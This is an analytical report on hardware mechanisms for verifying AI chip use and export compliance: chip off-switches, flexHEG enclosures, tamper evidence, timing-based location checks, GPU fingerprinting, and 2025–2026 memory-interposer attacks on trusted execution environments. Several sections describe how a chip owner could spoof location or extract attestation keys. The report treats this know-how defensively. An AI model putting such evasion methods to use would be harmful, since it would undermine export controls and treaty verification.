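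The chip has plenty of space for added protection, since blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of its transistors, though Ansari's worry that 40,000 transistors leave little room seems reasonable for a single block. The main design also needs less protection against side channels than a conventional security chip, because it has no secret key to leak. It does need protection against induced faults, since a fault could make a block accept a bad licence without revealing anything. The engineering time is harder to estimate, because chip designers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a layout that is already crowded.

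In return, the attacker has to succeed many times on each chip. If an attacker can disable one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, the chance of disabling all 10,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that a majority is enough, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 150 per chip. At either rate, obtaining 10,000 working chips would be very expensive.

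The calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If all 10,000 are copies of one circuit with a logical flaw, an attacker who finds the flaw once can use it on every chip. This is the cheap, general attack that Rohlf warns about. Petrie proposes to defend against it by mixing several kinds of block. Some would have secret keys shared in advance with the authoriser, and others would check only whether a licence contains the right bits of a large stored secret. He estimates that, after five years of use, an attacker would need about a year of guessing to forge a licence for this last kind of block. That protection is fairly weak, but it would remain if someone broke the cryptography in all the other kinds.

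#### The problems outside the chip

The strongest attack on the off-switch may be on the authoriser's key rather than the chip. Someone who steals the key can license everything, and the 10,000 blocks will accept the licences. Destroying every copy of the key can eventually disable every chip that depends on it. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places and requiring several parties to sign, but he leaves open who should decide on authorisation.

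Who holds the licensing key would be one of the most difficult questions for rival states. If one state holds it, that state can shut down the other's data centres. If both have to sign, either can shut down the other's by refusing. A state that runs its economy or its army on these chips would probably want a very long licence period, but a long period also gives a state that cheats more time before its chips stop working.

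The nonces create another problem because they have to leave the data centre. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes and accepts that this may worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected from outside networks. That figure fits a chip with roughly 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks and a 128-bit nonce for each would output 160 kilobytes per round of licences, enough for dozens of pages of text. Encrypted text looks like random numbers, so the owner couldn't tell by inspection whether a malicious circuit was hiding stolen data among the nonces.

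One of Petrie's alternative blocks could help with this because it makes each nonce from a fixed block number and a counter instead of random numbers. An owner who knows the block numbers could predict each nonce and confirm that nothing else was leaving. But the counter depends on permanent memory inside the block, and writing to that memory needs a high-voltage source outside the block, which an attacker, who may be the owner, might disable.

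### One processor in a protective case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called flexHEG that could both stop a chip and show what it has computed, whereas an off-switch can only stop it. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the report.

In a flexHEG device, the AI chip and its memory sit inside a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through this processor. It can therefore measure the chip's work, sign statements about it and, if the parties agree, block work that breaks a rule. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can also combine their measurements. A data centre could prove that it had trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

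If someone tampers with the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. The response could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses on it. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper-response system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which protects the owner from a hostile verifier.

In the embedded design, the trust boundary runs around each security block, so the rest of the chip is untrusted, as are the circuits that carry nonces and licences. In flexHEG, the boundary is the wall of the enclosure, and the verifier has to trust much more of what is inside it.

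Moving the boundary outwards lets an attacker concentrate on the enclosure, its sensors or its openings for power, data and cooling, instead of having to edit thousands of circuits. The guarantee processor also runs software that its operators can update. This makes it much more useful than a fixed circuit, but a programming error would affect every device that runs the software. The defences are to publish the design so that both states can examine it, and to require regular updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest every three months as an example. They also propose requiring several states to sign each update, because whoever can approve one can change what all the devices do.

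FlexHEG devices also have a signing key that attackers can target, which the main off-switch design avoids. An attacker who extracts the key from a device can produce false statements that look genuine. Giving each device its own key satisfies Rohlf's test, because the attacker has to repeat the extraction for each one, but a shared key would fail it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical companion to the flexHEG report, considers enclosures around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several chips or a whole rack. A rack-sized enclosure needs fewer walls per chip, and inspectors can check it more quickly. It also contains more equipment, so technicians have to open it more often to replace broken parts. For each repair, the verifier must either send someone or trust the owner.

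False alarms are also a practical danger. If each enclosure gives one false alarm in a hundred years, a data centre with 100,000 enclosures will have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. The operator loses time and perhaps part of a training run if each alarm only wipes a key, but loses 1% of its chips every year, without having done anything wrong, if each alarm destroys the chip. A less sensitive sensor would reduce these losses but make it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection. Destroying the chip automatically seems hard to justify until designers have data from real use.

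### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Designers of these chips disagree about whether the hardware has to prevent tampering or only reveal it. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, so the same enclosure can be tamper-proof against a smuggler but not against a state. They require tamper-evident hardware to let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply. An enclosure can also respond to an attack automatically by wiping its keys, but this works only if its sensors detect the attack in time.

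The flexHEG proposals set the higher standard. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible effort could flout them. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that resists even highly motivated states, whereas Ansari considers tamper evidence the right goal against states. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), making either kind of protection compatible with advanced AI chips at an acceptable price and scale is an outstanding challenge.

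The protection a chip needs depends largely on how much the attacker minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues take three levels from the CNAS report. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a great deal and don't care who finds out. Tamper evidence can deter the first two kinds of attacker if inspections are frequent enough, but the hardware itself has to prevent misuse by the third.

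A state that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits is most likely a covert adversary. To train a large model, it would also need to tamper with many chips, which makes the tampering easier to detect. Suppose it has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random will find at least one altered chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the probability falls to about 78%. Both figures assume that the inspectors have a complete list of chips and choose the sample themselves. If the owner could steer them towards unaltered chips, the figures would not hold, however good the seals were.

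Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch a violation before it is complete. If inspectors visit every six months and a forbidden training run takes three months, the owner can start just after one visit and finish before the next. The inspectors will find the broken seals, but the model will already exist. Wiping the keys automatically helps even if the enclosure can't keep the attacker out, because the chip will stop signing reports and the verifier will notice the same day.

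Petrie and colleagues want tamper-proof enclosures, but they also give an argument for relying on detection. Their simple game-theoretic model suggests that an agreement would be stable if the other side detects cheating early enough that the cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the parties believe that uncoordinated development has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and they value winning at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These thresholds fit a short calculation in which losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. Slower detection raises the cheater's chance of winning, and with it the value of cheating. The hardware doesn't have to prevent cheating, as long as the other side finds out quickly and can respond.

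The numbers are only illustrative, and a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% would reach a different answer. Still, for declared data centres that inspectors can enter, tamper-evident hardware with frequent checks is probably the better first goal. The companion report on technical options similarly describes tamper-evident enclosures as useful where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to prevent misuse immediately. Petrie and colleagues also expect early versions to rely heavily on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras.

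Smuggled chips meet neither condition. Their new owner will never let an inspector in, so a seal would not deter tampering. An off-switch could still stop such a chip when its licence runs out, if the switch can resist an attacker who has nothing to lose from being discovered. Without an off-switch, the exporter can't act until it finds out that the chip is missing.

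## Location checks for exported chips

An exporter usually can't tell whether its AI chips are still in the country where it sold them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says smugglers exploit this by using a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

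A location check would at least alert the exporter to a problem. GPS is a poor choice because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) adds that a chip's owner can fake the signals with about $200 of equipment, and proposes timing the chip's replies to messages instead.

### How a reply time limits the distance

The check uses a landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place.

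1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key produced it after the challenge went out.
4. The landmark uses the time between challenge and reply to calculate how far away the chip could be.

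If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds (ms), the signal spent at most 2.5 ms travelling each way. Light covers 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is within 750 km of the landmark. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 500 km if the signal went through fibre. The true distance is probably much shorter, because cables take detours, routers add delays and the chip needs time to sign. With several landmarks, each limit gives a circle around its landmark, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

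A chip's owner can delay its reply to a landmark but can't make the reply travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. The burden is thus on the owner to show that the chip is in a permitted country.

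Ruling out mainland China should be easy in much of Southeast Asia. Kuala Lumpur is almost 2,000 km from the mainland, so a landmark there can rule it out if the reply arrives within 13 ms, even assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hanoi is only a little over 100 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues also single out users near such borders as needing unusually high accuracy.

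The 750 km limit is based on the speed of light in a vacuum, so it holds whatever the owner does, but the 500 km limit assumes that the signal went through ordinary fibre. Microwave links carry signals at almost the vacuum speed, so an owner who built a chain of them could pass a 500 km check with a chip that was farther away.

Some methods get smaller circles by assuming typical internet speeds, which is riskier. An example in the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses 0.03 ms per kilometre, so a 6 ms round trip puts the chip within 100 km. Over a direct fibre line, which needs only 0.005 ms per kilometre, the chip could be 600 km away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could use "dark fibre", private lines that avoid the congestion of the public internet, to make a chip appear to be somewhere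 else. Verifiers can defend against this by using the speed of light in a vacuum in their calculations and accepting a larger circle.

### What the result assumes, and who could test it

The arithmetic is the most reliable part of the check. The table lists the assumptions the check also depends on, and how well each holds up against a smuggling network and against a state.

| Assumption | Who could test it | Against a smuggler | Against a state |
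|---|---|---|---|
| The signing key stays in the chip. | Hardware-security laboratories that attack chips physically | It probably holds, because each chip has its own key and every extraction reduces the profit. | It is doubtful, because a state has the laboratories to extract keys. |
| The key belongs to the chip that the exporter sold. | The manufacturer's production engineers and outside auditors | It holds if the register of chips and keys is accurate. | It fails if the state has someone in the factory or can alter the register. |
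| The landmarks are honest. | Network-security specialists and red teams | It probably holds. | It fails for any landmark that the state has hacked or can give orders to. |
| The landmarks are close enough, and their recorded positions are right. | Researchers who measure internet delays | It holds where the exporter has paid for enough servers. | The state may refuse to host any. |
| The signal travels no faster than the verifier assumes. | Telecommunications engineers | It probably holds at fibre speed. | It holds only at the vacuum speed. |
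| The chip is switched on and connected. | Export investigators | It fails for chips in transit or kept offline. | It fails for chips in undeclared data centres. |

Researchers had studied how to use internet delays to check locations before anyone applied the idea to AI chips. *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a system that uses delays to check where a website's server is.

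Alpay and Alpay's tests with rented graphics processors (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) show how much the position of the landmarks matters. With 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the check could not rule out that a machine supposedly in Sofia was in Reykjavik. They then used 169 probes from a public measurement network. They discarded one that reported an impossibly short time from a distant place; its recorded location was presumably wrong. The other 168 placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of the data centre where its provider said it was. For an older GPU with no landmark that close, the precision was only 270 km.

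Discarding the landmark that disagrees with the rest protects against a single bad landmark, but not against an attacker who controls most of them. Another attack is possible if the chip measures the delay itself. A practitioner quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says the owner of a private data centre can imitate the landmarks inside the building, so the chip appears to be a few milliseconds from servers that are really on another continent. This breaks the assumption that the chip is communicating with the real landmarks. To defend against this, the landmarks must sign their messages too.

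### A smuggler can stay silent

IAPS thinks that timing checks combined with a central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for most attackers other than states. That seems right for faking a location, but a smuggler may not need to fake one, because a chip that stays offline never responds to the landmark. A shell company that plans to disappear behaves like a covert adversary only until the chips arrive, since it has little to fear from discovery after that.

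The check is therefore most useful against distributors and cloud companies that want to stay in business. An exporter could also limit how many chips it loses to shell companies by delivering in batches and sending each one only after the check shows that the previous batch is in the right country.

A state can attack almost every assumption in the table, but it would have to keep up the deception for every chip it moved, for as long as the checks continued. Location is also less informative under a treaty between states than for export controls, because it doesn't reveal unregistered chips or what the registered ones are computing.

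### Recognising a chip by its manufacturing differences

An owner who extracts a chip's key can leave a cheap decoy behind to answer every challenge while the chip goes to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to prevent this by identifying each chip from its manufacturing differences, which are unique to each GPU and slightly affect the timing of its operations. One of the two researchers works at TamperSec, a hardware-security company.

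The test program makes the many processing units of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip, and the program records this order as a fingerprint. Because the chip's owner could store and replay a single fingerprint, the program also takes a random number, called a seed, which changes which parts of the chip race and how long each one waits. The manufacturer records each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it, and the landmark later requests the fingerprint for a seed it has never used before.

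Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs to register the chip and tried to recognise it from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

For an exporter with 100,000 chips, an error rate of 1.2% would mean about 1,200 false alarms in every round of checks. Two runs per check might remove nearly all of them, but the interval still allows an error rate of 1.5%. The test measured how often the closest match among 24 chips was the right one, but an exporter needs to know how often a different chip would pass as the one it sold. Tee and Happel say the method needs tests on many more chips, at different temperatures and over the chips' working lives.

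Registering a chip for five years of daily checks would take the manufacturer almost 12 hours, because it would need 1,825 seeds and eight runs per seed, at 2.9 seconds per run. The manufacturer would also have to guard the recorded answers, because anyone who stole them could program a decoy to give the same answers.

The running time causes a more serious problem. If it varies by 1%, the uncertainty is 29 ms, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. An owner who made the program 7% faster would gain about 200 ms, enough for a round trip to the other side of the world. Tee and Happel recognise that a faster program would let the owner move the chip undetected, and they call for repeated red-teaming. Their program can currently help to identify a chip but not to locate it. To locate a chip, the program would have to finish within a few milliseconds or take almost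 exactly the same time on every run.

Alpay and Alpay also combine a fingerprint with timing, and argue that this stops an owner from passing the challenge to a different machine. Their evidence for the fingerprint is weaker. They could tell two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but the GPUs were different models, and the claim that chips of the same model differ rests on earlier research. In their B200 test, the timed reply came from a network port on the host computer and didn't involve the GPU, so an owner could put that port near the landmark and keep the GPU elsewhere. Their certificate shows that nobody has altered the two measurements since they were taken, but not that both came from the same place.

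### Other checks possible within a year

Avellar and Grunewald review ten checks that the US government or exporters could introduce in about a year, six of them for location. They rate three of the six as highly effective: timing a chip's replies, inspecting the site and asking for randomly chosen chips back. They estimate that the firmware for timing would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more cautious assessment of timing, in which the method would take two to four years and be fairly imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for timing seems fair when the adversary is a smuggler but too generous when it is a state.

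Inspectors can be fooled as well. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe how dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers allegedly stood in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The scheme exploited the assumption that a machine with the right label is the right machine. The defence is to switch on a sample of the chips and have them sign a challenge, which a dummy can't do.

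For random returns, the US Commerce Department or an auditor would pick serial numbers from a central register and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a buyer has sent half its chips to China, a request for five chips has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of including none of the smuggled ones. The method assumes that nobody can bring a chip back from China in time or pass off another chip as the missing one, so embassy staff would need training to recognise swapped serial numbers. The returns would be a small burden on honest owners, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

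Avellar and Grunewald recommend running the cheap timing check continuously and sending inspectors when it gives an unusual result. None of these checks would detect a Chinese company that rents chips legally installed in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap by requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

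### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to be trackable. Members of both parties introduced it in 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the White House had not endorsed it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports from unnamed sources that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

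The act leaves the choice of technique to the Commerce Department. Eastland describes the requirement as either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion. Inventory monitoring could be much weaker if it lets owners report their own stock. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips in government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*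 (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays and data from the servers.

Nvidia describes the software as a small program that customers install on their servers. It collects signed evidence from each GPU, and Nvidia's own service checks whether the GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered. These signed checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the H100 and H200 don't have them. The owner controls the computer the program runs on and can remove it. Nvidia can notice when a GPU stops reporting and stop selling to that customer. That threat matters to a cloud company, but not to a shell company that has already disappeared.

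### Is a location check a back door?

A chip's owner may worry that a device able to report its location can also do other things. In 2025 Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about this. Vietnam Star reports that they warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It argued that any such feature would also give hackers a way in. When it later announced its location service, it again denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware.

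A timing check only requires the chip to sign a number, so it doesn't need a kill switch or a way to send commands to the chip. IAPS presents the method as a way for owners to make checkable claims about their chips, without letting anyone monitor them at will. But its report also suggests that regulators could later disable or slow down chips whose location they can't confirm, and the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. Chinese buyers therefore have good reason to ask what a future firmware update might add.

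Technical measures can address some of the owner's fears. The owner can pass all messages through its own gateway and block everything except the challenge and the reply. If the signature method allows only one valid answer to each challenge, the chip cannot hide other data in that answer, and the owner can check the answer with the public key. A malicious circuit could still send a little information by varying how long it takes to reply. The owner could hide those variations by adding delay, but that would enlarge the circle in which the chip could be located and make the owner's claim about its location less convincing.

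Fleet Intelligence deals with part of the problem by being open source and unable to change settings on the customer's machines. It also continuously sends Nvidia data on the chips' workload, power draw and faults. A commercial customer may welcome that as a maintenance service, but a rival state would probably refuse it because the data would show an American company when its data centres were busy. A check between states would have to send only the signed reply.

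## Confidential computing and the attacker with physical access

A verifier has little reason to trust a chip's signed reply if the chip's owner can extract the signing key. Many designs protect such keys with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's other software and its operator. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell TEEs to cloud customers as "confidential computing". These companies assume that the data centre's operator will keep attackers away from the hardware. A verification system that uses TEEs in a suspect's data centre therefore relies on the suspect to do so, and in 2025 academic researchers showed that an owner could exploit this cheaply.

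### How a machine vouches for itself

Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a trusted execution environment (TEE) lets one company run a chip while another secures it and the customer controls the data. The chip can also attest that it ran the program the customer wanted. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others).

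Nvidia's AI chips depend on these products, because the GPU sits in a server whose main processor comes from Intel or AMD. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the parts fit together:

1. The GPU checks its own firmware as it starts.
2. The main processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts what that machine keeps in memory.
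3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret key and encrypt the data that passes between them.
4. The customer asks for signed reports on the hardware and its software, and checks the signatures against the makers' certificates before sending any data.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that on Intel servers, the reports from both SGX and TDX ultimately depend on a single Intel-certified component, which holds a key for that machine. Anyone who trusts Intel can therefore accept a report from a server they have never seen, which would be very convenient for a verifier that can't station an inspector beside every rack.

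Lucid Computing, a start-up of about 50 people, is building on this idea. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes its software, which runs inside the TEEs of AI chips, checks whether a particular model is running or whether the chip is training one, and sends out only a yes or a no. Chief executive Kristian Rönn says this protects industry secrets and users' privacy. The article also notes that the approach can't detect training in hidden data centres and depends on the goodwill of the inspected party. That dependence is a serious weakness if Lucid relies on the chip makers' attestation without adding physical protection, because the owner could use a stolen key to sign a false "yes".

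A TEE in the prover's building keeps the prover's model fairly safe, since the verifier can't touch the server, but it protects the verifier's evidence much less because the prover has physical access.

### What the chip makers leave out of scope

AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect a virtual machine from a malicious hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several virtual machines. In a presentation for AMD, Singh lists "offline" physical attacks, such as reading what remains in memory after someone cuts the power, among those SEV-SNP should prevent. AMD's security notices exclude physical attacks on the memory of a running server, citing the threat model in a white paper that AMD (2020) published a year before the first processors with SEV-SNP.

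Intel made a similar exclusion in 2021. It now summarises the exclusion by saying that data has limited confidentiality, and no protection against being altered or replayed, when the attacker has physical access to the memory.

Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. They also say that devices attached to the memory connections should not be able to leak data or code, which suggests that Nvidia regards these as basic attacks. But they leave the protection of the server's main memory to Intel and AMD, who exclude such attacks. A buyer who read only Nvidia's paper could easily think that main memory was protected against them.

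Intel's own documents can mislead in the same way. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection against "memory probing" among the objectives of TDX. This claim is true in the narrow sense that a probe reads only encrypted data. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, criticizes chip makers for not making these exclusions prominent.

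For a cloud customer, the exclusions are a reasonable trade-off. The customer mainly fears other tenants, hackers who take over the server's software, and administrators who snoop remotely. A large cloud company already has guards and vetted technicians, and would lose business if customers caught it attaching probes to their servers. In return, customers also got more protected memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel weakened its memory encryption when it raised the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the old limit would have ruled out a lot of AI work.

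When the data-centre owner is the suspect, the guards and technicians work for the attacker.

### Three attacks in 2025

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all break the assumption that nobody can watch or alter the traffic between a processor and its memory. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack using a device that KU Leuven says costs less than €50. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works on systems with DDR4, an older generation of server memory. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes a separate attack by Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Researchers from the same two universities then extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory and called the result TEE.fail.

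| Attack | What the attacker needs | Products affected | Equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard, and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | It can expose the keys that sign SGX reports. |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | About $1,000 | An attacker with the stolen keys can forge SGX reports. |
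| TEE.fail | Physical access, and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An attacker can forge SGX and TDX reports and pass Nvidia's checks without protection. |

A data-centre owner already has everything in the second column.

TEE.fail is the most worrying of the three for verification. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel servers that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With those keys they could sign any report, on any processor. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU work without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. They had broken the link between the GPU's report and the machine doing the work, so they didn't need to break into the GPU. On AMD's newest processors they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual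 machine, which is serious but doesn't by itself let an attacker forge the processor's reports.

Chuang and colleagues examined blockchain services that use TEEs so that users don't have to trust the people who run the servers. Many of these services let a server join from any location if its attestation looks valid, and treaty negotiators might make the same mistake. On BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, a dishonest operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without anyone noticing.

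The price would not deter a state. Even buying a separate $1,000 set of equipment for each of 10,000 servers would cost an owner $10 million, the budget RAND assigns to an OC4 operation. The owner could spend far less by moving one set from server to server.

### The vendors' replies and the attacks of 2026

Intel and AMD replied that the attacks were out of scope. Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and did not change that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently a reply to Battering RAM, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

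Intel added that anyone who relies on a platform "should understand the physical protection properties" of it. This is good advice, but following it requires a verifier to find out who guards the server, which it had hoped attestation would make unnecessary.

The scope of these protections isn't entirely fixed. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different attack that needed physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model. AMD also lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors, but doesn't say which attacks they stop. A verifier shouldn't rely heavily on these mitigations until outsiders have tested them.

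In 2026 researchers also broke AMD's protections without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that an attack called Fabricked lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and its discoverers say it works every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. AMD derives a processor's attestation keys from this secret, so a firmware update probably can't restore trust in a processor whose secret has leaked. Both attacks come from a malicious host, which AMD did set out to stop. A locked server room would therefore not be enough for a verifier if the owner still controlled the software.

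### Would the proposed repairs work against an owner?

After TEE.fail, several blockchain services began accepting only servers in known cloud facilities or processors on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) has organisations endorse machines, on the grounds that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic for now. Both ideas help a customer who trusts a big cloud company and wants to exclude servers run by strangers, but they do little for a treaty partner, because the party being verified owns the data centre.

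Guards could still help if neither state controlled them alone. The states could share a small facility for sensitive checks, such as comparing a model with its earlier cryptographic commitment. Watching a few dozen servers together would be far easier than watching every server in both countries. But this facility could only check what the prover brought to it, so the verifier would still need evidence of what the other data centres were running.

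*Tamper evidence.* All three attacks require someone to install a device in the server, so a sealed case would make them much riskier for a covert adversary. The seal has to enclose the memory modules as well as the processor, because the weak point is the connection between them. An owner who extracts a key before inspectors seal the server can keep using it, so inspectors should seal servers before delivery or create new keys inside the case once it is closed. If they later find a broken seal, they have to stop accepting that server's key, even if the damage has been well repaired.

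*Redesigned memory encryption.* Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, so an observer can tell when data repeats. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix current processors with an update. Some of Intel's recent server processors can check whether anyone has altered the data in memory. Intel recommends this check against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't stop an observer from watching for repeated data.

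*SecDDR* (2022), a research design, protects the connection between processor and memory and has each memory module prove its identity with a key from its manufacturer. This would prevent many attacks on that connection, but it would add the memory manufacturer to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. A state might not accept having to trust another foreign supplier. Other physical attacks, such as induced faults, would also remain possible even with better encryption.

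*More than one chain of trust.* A server with an Nvidia GPU already relies on two vendors, but in a way that weakens security. If the main processor's report is false, the GPU's report no longer shows where the work took place, so an attacker needs to break only one vendor's protections. It is much better to require independent evidence from two systems that can each expose a false report, and the network-tap design applies this idea with processors that the parties distrust. The systems have to differ in more than their manufacturer, though. TEE.fail observed memory traffic on both Intel and AMD servers with the same cheap equipment, so an owner who could attack one could probably attack the other. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are also all American companies, so a Chinese verifier would have little reason to treat them as independent of one another.

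### What a hardware-security reviewer would have asked

A reviewer would probably have started with the chip makers' scope statements and asked who guards the server. AMD had published its exclusions by January 2020 and Intel by 2021, so anyone could have seen, without waiting for a successful attack, that a design that left the server with the prover was outside the stated scope.

The attack was also foreseeable. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had already shown that watching an SGX machine's memory traffic could reveal secrets, and judged the cost manageable for a motivated attacker. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of that equipment at about $170,000. The fall to under $1,000 matters a great deal to a company worried about hobbyists but changes very little for a treaty between states. A reviewer considering state attackers would have rejected the assumption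 even at $170,000, which is less than 0.02% of the budget RAND gives an OC5 operation.

What an attacker gains from a single key depends on how the keys are distributed. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, kept the same master key in a TEE on every validator, so the researchers could expose the whole network's confidential data by attacking one machine. Giving each machine its own key helps, but it isn't enough if one stolen key can sign reports for work on thousands of other machines. The verifier also needs a register with one key for each declared server, and should challenge all the servers at the same time so that an unusual number of reports from one key stands out. The owner could still defeat this by stealing every key, but would have to repeat the attack on every server, as Rohlf's test requires.

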